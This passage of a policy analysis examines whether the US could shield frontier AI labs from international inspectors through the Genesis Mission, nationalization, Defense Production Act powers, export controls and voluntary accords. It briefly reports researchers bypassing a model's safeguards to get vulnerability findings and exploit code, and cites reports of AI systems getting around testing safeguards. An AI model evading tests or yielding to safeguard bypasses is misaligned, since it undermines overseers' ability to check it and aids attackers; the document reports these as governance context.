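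A government project would still make American intentions look more hostile, particularly if Congress described its purpose as winning a race. Refusing all inspections would make this worse, because China could then learn about the program only by spying. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how frightened governments behave, exempting the program from inspection could make it less safe from attack.

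### Whether one state project would be easier to control

Aschenbrenner expected a government project to help with diplomacy as well as security. He wanted the United States and its closest allies to build superintelligence together, then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build their own. He modeled this on the 1950s bargain in which Washington offered civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to make bombs.

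A single government project would have practical advantages in an international agreement. The President could order it to pause, whereas stopping several private labs might take a new law and years of lawsuits. Inspectors would have one main site to visit, and officials would not have to protect one company's secrets from another. The government also knows how to guard buildings and vet employees, while most companies would struggle to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

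The Manhattan Project had all these protections, and spies still stole the design of the bomb. Putting everyone who understands the most advanced methods into one program also gives spies a single target. A government AI project would still leave inspectors with the harder part of their job, which is finding out whether anyone else is training a large model in secret. They would have to look for other data centers whether the declared one belonged to Google or the Army.

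The US government also does not need to own AI labs to make international commitments about them. Congress required private American chemical companies by law to accept inspections, and it could do the same for AI labs.

The aftermath of the Manhattan Project is the closest historical test. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspected the rest, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and objected to intrusive inspections. That August, the Atomic Energy Act cut off most nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

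Although the Manhattan Project was secret, the US government owned all of it and could therefore offer to open it to inspection. The project led to an ambitious proposal for international inspection, but Washington also wanted to protect its monopoly and set terms that the Soviet Union would not accept. A state-run AGI project would probably put an American president in the same position, with more authority to make a deal than if private labs ran the work, but also more reluctance to give anything up.

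### The order that created the Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." A White House press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead describes the mission as inspired by the Apollo program. Nothing in the order copies the Manhattan Project's organization.

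The order puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of the work and gives general leadership to the President's science adviser. The Department of Energy is a sensible choice because it owns 17 national laboratories, several of which began in the Manhattan Project, and some of the fastest computers in the world. Some of the laboratories design nuclear weapons, and others run particle accelerators and similar equipment that thousands of outside scientists use.

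The main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models, and robotic laboratories that can run experiments under an AI's direction. The Secretary had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem, if Congress provided the money. The order also required a list of at least 20 national challenges in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

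The platform must meet security standards appropriate to its mission, including the rules on classified information. Outside users need vetting and authorization, and partner organizations must follow privacy and export-control rules when they use federal data, models or computers. These conditions could make it harder for an inspector to log in to the platform. They don't apply to what OpenAI or Google does with its own models in its own data centers, even if the company is a Genesis partner.

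The order directs the Secretary to write policies on the ownership of inventions made under the mission, including those from AI-directed experiments. It does not give the government ownership of any company's models, or give the Energy Department the power to make a company take part.

The AI labs joined the Genesis Mission through memorandums of understanding, which usually state the parties' intentions without binding them. According to the think tank IFP, at least 24 organizations had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Members of a separate Genesis consortium contribute computing power, AI usage, expertise or other support, and get access to the Energy Department's data, experts and facilities in return.

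### Who pays for Genesis

The mission began with a Manhattan-sized comparison and no dedicated budget. Most of its early money came from the Energy Department's ordinary science funding. Congress had also provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the department's nuclear weapons agency in the 2025 tax and spending law, and IFP reports that some of this went to Genesis. The main figures that officials and companies have announced overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total:

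| Source of support | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department awards | $320 million | Building the platform |
| Energy Department competition | $293 million | Research teams working on the challenges |
| More than 15 federal agencies, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Research awards, data and facilities across government |
| 11 companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |

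The largest federal funding figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Officials did not say how much of the money was new or how many years it would cover. Even if agencies spent it all in one year, it would be about a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell calculated for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

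The administration's 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum technology, which would support the Genesis Mission and build new AI supercomputers. IFP reported that the House had signaled it would leave the money out, while the Senate was still deciding. In November 2026, a year after the launch, the mission's director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more funding (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

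Gil also told Axios that he wants a bipartisan law because a later President could cancel an executive order (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). A bill introduced in December 2025 would give the order the force of law. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025), lists two Republican cosponsors and no Democrats.

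Some of the resistance to the Genesis Mission comes from people who like the idea. At a congressional hearing that AIP covered, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, was enthusiastic about Genesis but said that the administration's cuts to science, including a proposed 7 percent cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science, would damage it. A year into the mission, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

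The companies' contributions are large compared with the federal awards. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that Nvidia had committed $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. OpenAI's pledge to Genesis equals the maximum the Pentagon could have paid it under their 2025 agreement. The companies are offering products and credits rather than cash, presumably valued at their own prices, so the pledges cost them less than the stated amounts. They also gain customers who learn to work with their tools. In the Manhattan Project, the government paid the contractors.

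On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic was among the contributors to the Genesis Mission, a national science program that includes weapons research. Less than two weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's products were still being kept out of military systems when the White House made its announcement, so officials do not consistently treat a whole company as a national security asset.

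### Who directs the research

In the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department chooses the challenges, and scientists compete for grants to work on them. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 awards from July. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Groves could tell a contractor exactly what to produce, but the Genesis teams proposed their own projects and will mostly run them.

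The department started with 26 challenges, which IFP saw as the mission's main weakness. The Manhattan Project had one goal, and everyone involved could tell whether they had reached it. IFP recommended choosing a handful of priorities with measurable results and deciding whether the platform or the challenges mattered more. In July, the White House instead expanded the mission to include childhood cancer, veterans' health, bridges and the analysis of space telescope data.

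### Whether Genesis trains frontier models

Genesis would most strengthen the exemption argument if the government were using it to train frontier models on its own computers. The order asks for computing that can support "large-scale model training," but the models it mentions are "scientific foundation models" for particular fields. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks. One trained on data from fusion experiments or proteins can be very useful without being able to write software or plan a cyberattack.

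In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will build a computer simulation of an experimental fusion machine. Others will predict the structure of RNA, design chips that survive radiation, and help operators run particle accelerators. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI in general, because the President had ordered federal agencies a few days earlier to use that name for it.

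Research teams that need a general-purpose model get one from the companies. In its July announcement, the department promised them "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners," along with time on government supercomputers. IFP expects that off-the-shelf language models won't be enough for many of the challenges and that teams will need to build specialized models. It also advises the department to create a new model only if that model would add something industry doesn't provide. Companies have put more than $100 billion into new AI data centers, far more than the government could spend on them.

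The Energy Department could still decide to train a large general-purpose model. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would help build a supercomputer called Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, with 100,000 of its advanced chips. A machine that size could carry out the kind of training run a treaty might limit. If the department used it that way, the government would own the computer, direct the run and probably own the weights, which would be close to a real Manhattan Project for AI. No public Genesis document describes such a plan.

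So far the government has leaned toward sharing. In August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which appears on the mission's home page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The name, at least, suggests that the models are meant for others to use, and a published model is unlikely to qualify for an exemption.

The mission's national security work will certainly stay closed. Its challenges include using AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of nuclear and conventional weapon parts, and tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. Much of the nuclear work will involve Restricted Data, so foreign inspectors could not expect to watch it. They would also have little reason to ask under an AI agreement that limits large training runs. Inspection would be difficult if the same supercomputer trained a large model one month and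 simulated warheads the next, but the government could avoid this by keeping the two kinds of work on separate machines.

### The partnership with Japan

In June 2026 Japan became the first foreign partner in Genesis. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* sets out a plan for each country to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum science, particle physics and laboratories run by AI and robots. The teams will have access to the Energy Department's supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku.

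The Genesis Mission suggests that putting AI under a national mission does not necessarily close it to foreigners. The order asked officials to look for international collaboration, and within seven months they had agreed to let Japanese scientists use computers at the Department of Energy, which makes American warheads. That agreement would make it harder for a President to argue later that everything under the Genesis name is too sensitive for any foreigner to see.

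The partnership is much weaker evidence that the government would admit inspectors. Japan is a close ally that pays half the cost, and its scientists come to do research that both governments have chosen. The joint list of subjects excludes the weapons challenges. An inspector would come under a treaty, possibly from a less friendly country, to look for violations. Officials can turn down a research visitor for any reason, but refusing an inspector could break the treaty.

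Congress may also restrict foreign researchers' current access to the national laboratories. In July 2026, the House voted 216 to 212 to pass a defense bill with an amendment that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of every Energy Department national laboratory, according to AIP. The Senate still had to act on the bill. Such a rule would apply to unclassified laboratories as well as those that design weapons, and it could keep out some treaty inspectors because of their nationality unless Congress added an exception for them.

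## Nationalization and control without ownership

A state-run AI program would leave private labs in business unless the government also took them over. Some politicians want the public to own a large part of the labs. In June 2026 the Trump administration found that it could decide who used a lab's newest models without owning any of the company.

### Who would answer an inspection request

Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets to government ownership. A minority equity stake is less than half of a company's shares. Soft nationalization means growing government control over companies that remain privately owned, for instance through licenses, mandatory reporting or rules on which customers a lab may serve.

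An inspectorate would send its request to the US government whether or not the government owned the lab, because treaties bind states. Ownership determines whose agreement the government needs. The owner of a private chemical plant can refuse consent, in which case officials have to get a warrant. If the government owned an AI lab, nobody else would have a right to object, and the officials who received the request could grant or refuse it themselves.

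A company's managers decide who enters its buildings without a shareholder vote, so a minority shareholder has no power over that decision. Under soft nationalization, managers would still decide, but a government order might forbid them to show foreigners anything important. Private ownership can help inspectors as well as hinder them, because a company that wants to prove it is complying with a treaty may be more willing to admit them than the government is.

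### Taking a company

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation," normally the market price. The public use requirement is easy to meet. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's houses for a private development because the city hoped to revive its economy, so national defense would surely qualify. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the amendment also protects trade secrets, which probably include model weights.

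The President almost certainly can't seize an AI lab without authority from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no statute authorized the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered giving Presidents a similar power in labor disputes and decided against it.

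Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. A President who seized an AI lab by decree would be in much the same position as Truman, or possibly a worse one if the country were at peace.

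The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President order goods for the armed forces and seize a plant whose owner refuses to supply them, with fair compensation. But it applies to goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use, a description that is hard to apply to an AI model that civilians also use. Congress could pass a new law allowing seizure, and the remaining obstacles would then be practical.

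The first obstacle to nationalization is the price. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). That is nearly a year's defense budget, and Google would cost several times more. The government could try to take only Google's AI research unit, but Google has built the unit's models into its search engine, email and cloud business, and separating them would take years.

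Researchers could also resign the day after the government bought a lab, and those who aren't American citizens might not get security clearances. Foreign customers would have reason to leave too. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, agreed in 2026 to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Many foreign customers already worry about sending their data to an American company, and sending it to an American government agency would be harder to defend to their boards.

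A rescue is perhaps the most likely way for the government to come to own a lab. The government took about 61 percent of General Motors in the company's 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in 2013. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. If investors stopped covering losses of that size, a government that thought the lab vital to national security might step in, and it would pay far less than $852 billion.

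### What the Defense Production Act can do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and must renew most of it every few years. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The remaining powers give the government a strong position as a customer. Title I lets it place rated orders, which companies must generally accept and fill before other orders. Willful refusal is a crime. Title III lets the government lend to producers or promise to buy their output. Section 705, in Title VII, lets it demand records from companies and inspect their premises.

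In October 2023, the Biden administration used Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

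Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026 presumably referred to Title I. Title I would have been an awkward fit because Anthropic was already willing to sell Claude, and Hegseth wanted it without two contract restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The government would have replied that it was ordering the same product, and that a ban on lawful military uses is not an ordinary term of sale. Hegseth never sent the order, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

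None of this lets the government keep foreign visitors out of a lab. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act could even help an inspectorate, because a national authority would need much the same reports that Biden ordered. The section protects information that a company supplies in confidence, but the President can release it after finding that secrecy would harm the national defense.

### The case for expecting soft nationalization

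Aschenbrenner predicted a single government-led project. Researchers responding to him thought full nationalization was possible but not the most likely way for Washington to take control. They agreed with him about the government's motive, since private American labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and the US government treats any threat to its superiority as unacceptable. They disagreed about the method, because the government has little reason to buy companies worth trillions of dollars and fight their shareholders in court if it can get what it wants more cheaply.

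The government could gradually gain control of a lab without buying it. Officials might first ask for reports on large training runs, then require approval in advance. They might ask who a lab's customers are, and later choose the customers. They could station staff inside a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, or put government representatives on its board. On this view, each new crisis adds another measure, until the government has extensive control without anyone having decided to nationalize the labs. Full acquisition would be a last resort, for example if a small company's AI could design viruses far deadlier than any natural one.

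The idea is weak because it covers nearly everything. Banks have resident examiners and drug companies need approval for each product, but people don't call either industry nationalized. A forecast that counts a defense contract as an early step toward nationalization will rarely be wrong. The idea is more useful as a prediction that controls will accumulate. The government's handling of new models in 2026 was the first real test of that prediction.

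### The government's control of new models in 2026

The 30-day government review in President Trump's June 2 executive order is voluntary, and under the order's text the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also said in a social media post, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, that it was not overseeing AI models and that doing so would be government overreach.

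Anthropic released two new models on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, went to the public. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to block access to the models by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticized the letter for not explaining the security concern.

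The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with the report could check these claims.

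The June 12 order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to the law firm, the order was new in two ways. It was the first control to treat a model itself as the controlled item; the January 2025 rule would have covered only weights. It also departed from the department's advice since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, while Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

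The order relied on a rule about military intelligence services, which was an odd basis for covering a Canadian accountant. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick later backed down, which probably left the court little to decide, so the legal theory is untested.

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it allowed certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. NBC Palm Springs reports that the government made such a request about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

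Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to have its own staff help with the tests, and to provide computing power for government research. DW reported that Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks as one reason for lifting the restrictions.

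The voluntary framework was ready in early August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as covering closed models with the most advanced abilities and national security risks, without defining either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, few of the company's employees could use it, and logs would record everyone who did. The companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune.

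On September 29, the President and six companies also signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it too is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

Events since June partly support the soft nationalization forecast. For a few weeks the government decided who could be a lab's customers, a step the forecast had placed fairly far along its scale of control. Companies then agreed to reviews they might otherwise have resisted. But the harshest measure lasted only 18 days, and afterward the administration chose to rely on agreements. The order's clause against mandatory licensing did not protect Anthropic, because it limits only what officials may do under that section.

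During those 18 days, a foreign inspector visiting an American data center would have needed a license to submit a prompt to Fable 5. The bureau that issues these licenses also escorts chemical weapons inspectors around American factories. The June letter applied to the two models and did not restrict who could enter a building, count chips or examine electricity records.

### The proposals for public shares

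In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock that the public would own. On June 18 he introduced a bill to impose it. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work first.

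*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a seven-member commission that would control the fund's shares. The President would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

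Calling the transfer a tax matters legally because the government would owe compensation for a taking. The companies would surely argue that a demand for half their stock is a taking, whatever it is called. They might also argue that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled on a narrower tax and avoided deciding whether Congress can tax wealth.

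The administration's idea is much smaller. President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in AI companies, and that "it would be a beautiful thing." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been pitching a government stake to officials for months. The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI was in early talks to give the government 5 percent, which would have been worth about $42.6 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Other leading labs would put the same share into a common fund, modeled on the one Alaska uses to pay residents a dividend from oil revenue.

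The other labs were less involved, and perhaps less eager. Four days later, PYMNTS (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company. Officials also disagreed about what to do with the money. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick favored a national investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

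Neither plan had become law by December 2026. Sanders introduced the bill with no official cosponsors, and it expires with this Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The talks with OpenAI have produced no publicly known agreement, and a deal on that scale would probably need an act of Congress.

### The arguments over ownership

Sanders argues that companies built AI from the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should share the wealth. He also wants the public to be able to slow the technology down, and he doesn't think a few executives should decide how it changes everyone's work. The argument about control is more persuasive, because ordinary taxes could collect a share of the profits but would not give the public a vote on whether a company releases a dangerous model.

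But the bill gives the public a reason not to use that vote. The fund would send every household a check that grows with the companies, so its commission would find it hard to slow them down. The payments are also uncertain. Paying everyone $1,000 would cost about $350 billion a year, far more than these companies pay in dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares and gradually lose its votes. The senator's office promises that the companies would bear any losses. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the stock, but a falling share price would still shrink the checks.

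People who want more government control for security reasons argue that if a model can break into computer networks, its maker should not be the only judge of whether it is safe to release. They also argue that a company can't protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service as well as a government can. Anthropic accepts part of this, writing in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts.

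In June, the government used its existing powers quickly but bluntly. An official's letter stopped a product used by hundreds of millions of people within hours, over an ability that other companies' models already had. Computer defenders also lost access to the model. This is a reason for a better procedure, which government ownership would not provide. A government that owned the lab could make the same mistake with nobody to contradict it in public.

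Free-market think tanks, including the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, oppose government ownership of business on principle. A government that owns shares in some companies and regulates all of them has a reason to favor the ones it partly owns. Managers start to care more about pleasing officials than customers, and private investors become wary. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control. Lichtenberg reports that Cato estimates the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies.

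They are right about the conflict of interest. Their alternative is weaker where national security is involved, because officials who lack formal powers still find ways to act. The government owned no part of Anthropic in June, and no licensing law for AI existed, which left the company without written rights. A statute would have protected it better by saying when the government could stop a release, what evidence it needed and how quickly a judge had to hear an appeal.

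### Which form gives the government most say over access

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much say comes with it. The government paid $8.9 billion for 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In the same year it got a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets the President veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. A golden share in an AI lab could include a veto over foreign visitors. The forms below run from the most say over access to the least:

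| Form | What the government could do about a foreign inspector | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Admit or refuse, as owner of the site | Nobody at the company |
| Golden share | Veto a visit, if the terms include that | Managers, on everything outside the veto |
| Export license, as in June 2026 | Block access to a model or controlled technology, but not to the building | Managers decide who enters |
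| Half the shares, as in Sanders's bill | Oppose a visit through the commission's votes | Private shareholders, managers and the independent commission |
| Defense Production Act | Collect records, and decide whether to release confidential ones | Managers decide who enters |
| Stake of 5 percent | Cast a small minority of the votes | Managers and the other shareholders |
| Voluntary review | Ask the company to keep a model secure for up to 30 days | The company can decline to take part |

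The export license ranks above owning half the shares as a way to control inspections because it targets foreigners, binds the company immediately and needs only an official's signature. Sanders's commission, with half the shares, would have to persuade or outvote the other owners, and its members might disagree with the President about inspections. Even a golden share would probably not cover inspectors unless its drafters thought to include them, and the published plans for AI stakes are about dividends.

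## Could the United States exempt frontier AI by calling it a national security matter?

The Pentagon contracts, the Genesis Mission and the June export order had other purposes than keeping foreign inspectors out of AI labs. According to the exemption argument, a President could use measures like these for that purpose too. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI agreement would depend on inspections, and inspectors could enter a country only if its government admitted them.
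2. The agreement or American law would contain a national security exception that the United States applied by its own judgment.
3. Defense contracts, state programs or government control of the labs would bring frontier AI development within that exception.
4. A President would use the exception.

Therefore the United States could keep frontier AI development from inspectors.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. But the United States has so far declined to join the agreement, so it doesn't currently need an exception.

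### Refusing to sign

International inspectors need a country's consent to work there. The OPCW can inspect American factories because the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it hadn't, it would not have to admit the inspectors. A President who wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of AI labs could refuse to sign an AI agreement, and nobody would need to decide whether a training run counted as defense work.

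The United States has cited national security to keep international inspectors out of biological sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but still has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have sent inspectors to biological sites, including private ones. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and the talks collapsed. Because the United States refused the whole protocol, it never had to rely on a security clause within it.

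They have taken a similar line on AI. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States declined to sign. That September Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI." A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that AI could help check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration evidently objected to controls on AI but not to verification itself.

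Trump repeated the refusal at the General Assembly on September 22, 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to people who warn about climate change. He also refused to "stifle growth" and promised that the government would watch AI through the Justice Department (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). These reasons would apply equally to a lab that had never sold to the Pentagon.

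A country can usually leave a treaty it has joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention each let a member withdraw on about three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests." In November 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Russia left about a year later.

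A country that withdraws from an agreement also gives up its right to inspect others. An exception is more useful to a President who wants an agreement in order to learn about foreign labs, especially Chinese ones, but also wants to keep some American sites closed. The United States was in roughly that position when it joined the nuclear protocol. It has not been in that position on AI, so an exemption would become an issue only if this administration changed its mind or a different one wanted such an agreement.

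### The appeal Washington stayed out of

On September 21, 2026, the day before Trump's speech, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. A press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries as the first supporters, including those of Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands. A day later, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the appeal, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

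In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Germany and Canada joined the call and the United States abstained, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). China also stayed out.

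Most of these countries have no frontier lab, so they give up little by asking for oversight of companies in California. But they have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, although those machines contain American parts and the US government has influenced where ASML can sell them. The European Commission can also demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act. It would still have that power if a President declared a lab a national security asset, and a lab that wanted to keep its European customers would still have to deal with the Commission.

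Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Treaties of this type set general aims first and leave binding limits to later agreements. The United States could therefore join without accepting inspections, which might make the convention easier for a reluctant President to sign but also less useful.

Leaders of companies that an exemption would shield have asked for more outside scrutiny. On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the fears about AI were overblown (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said that his administration already had tremendous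 criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

Anthropic has also proposed a global AI body, and Hallas thought the leaders' appeal echoed that proposal. On September 23 Amodei and Altman briefed the Security Council. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess the abilities of frontier models. Altman asked for common standards for measuring those abilities and for fast reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

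Executives risk little by making such proposals while their own government is refusing them, and a company near the front of a race can benefit from rules that slow everyone down. Still, if a President kept inspectors out of Anthropic to protect its secrets, the company might well be the first to object.

### Domestic auditors and a line to Beijing

A week after his speech, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

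The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), as well as the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, during training and after release. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

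The auditor is the closest thing to an inspector that the administration has accepted, but the two roles differ greatly. Each company finds its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, whereas an international body chooses the sites that OPCW inspectors visit, and their reports go to governments. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

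Amodei called the accord only "a start." Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

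According to Mascellino, the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. This leaves much of the rule-writing to the firms being audited. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both own data centers where other companies train frontier models, and inspectors would need access to those buildings to count chips.

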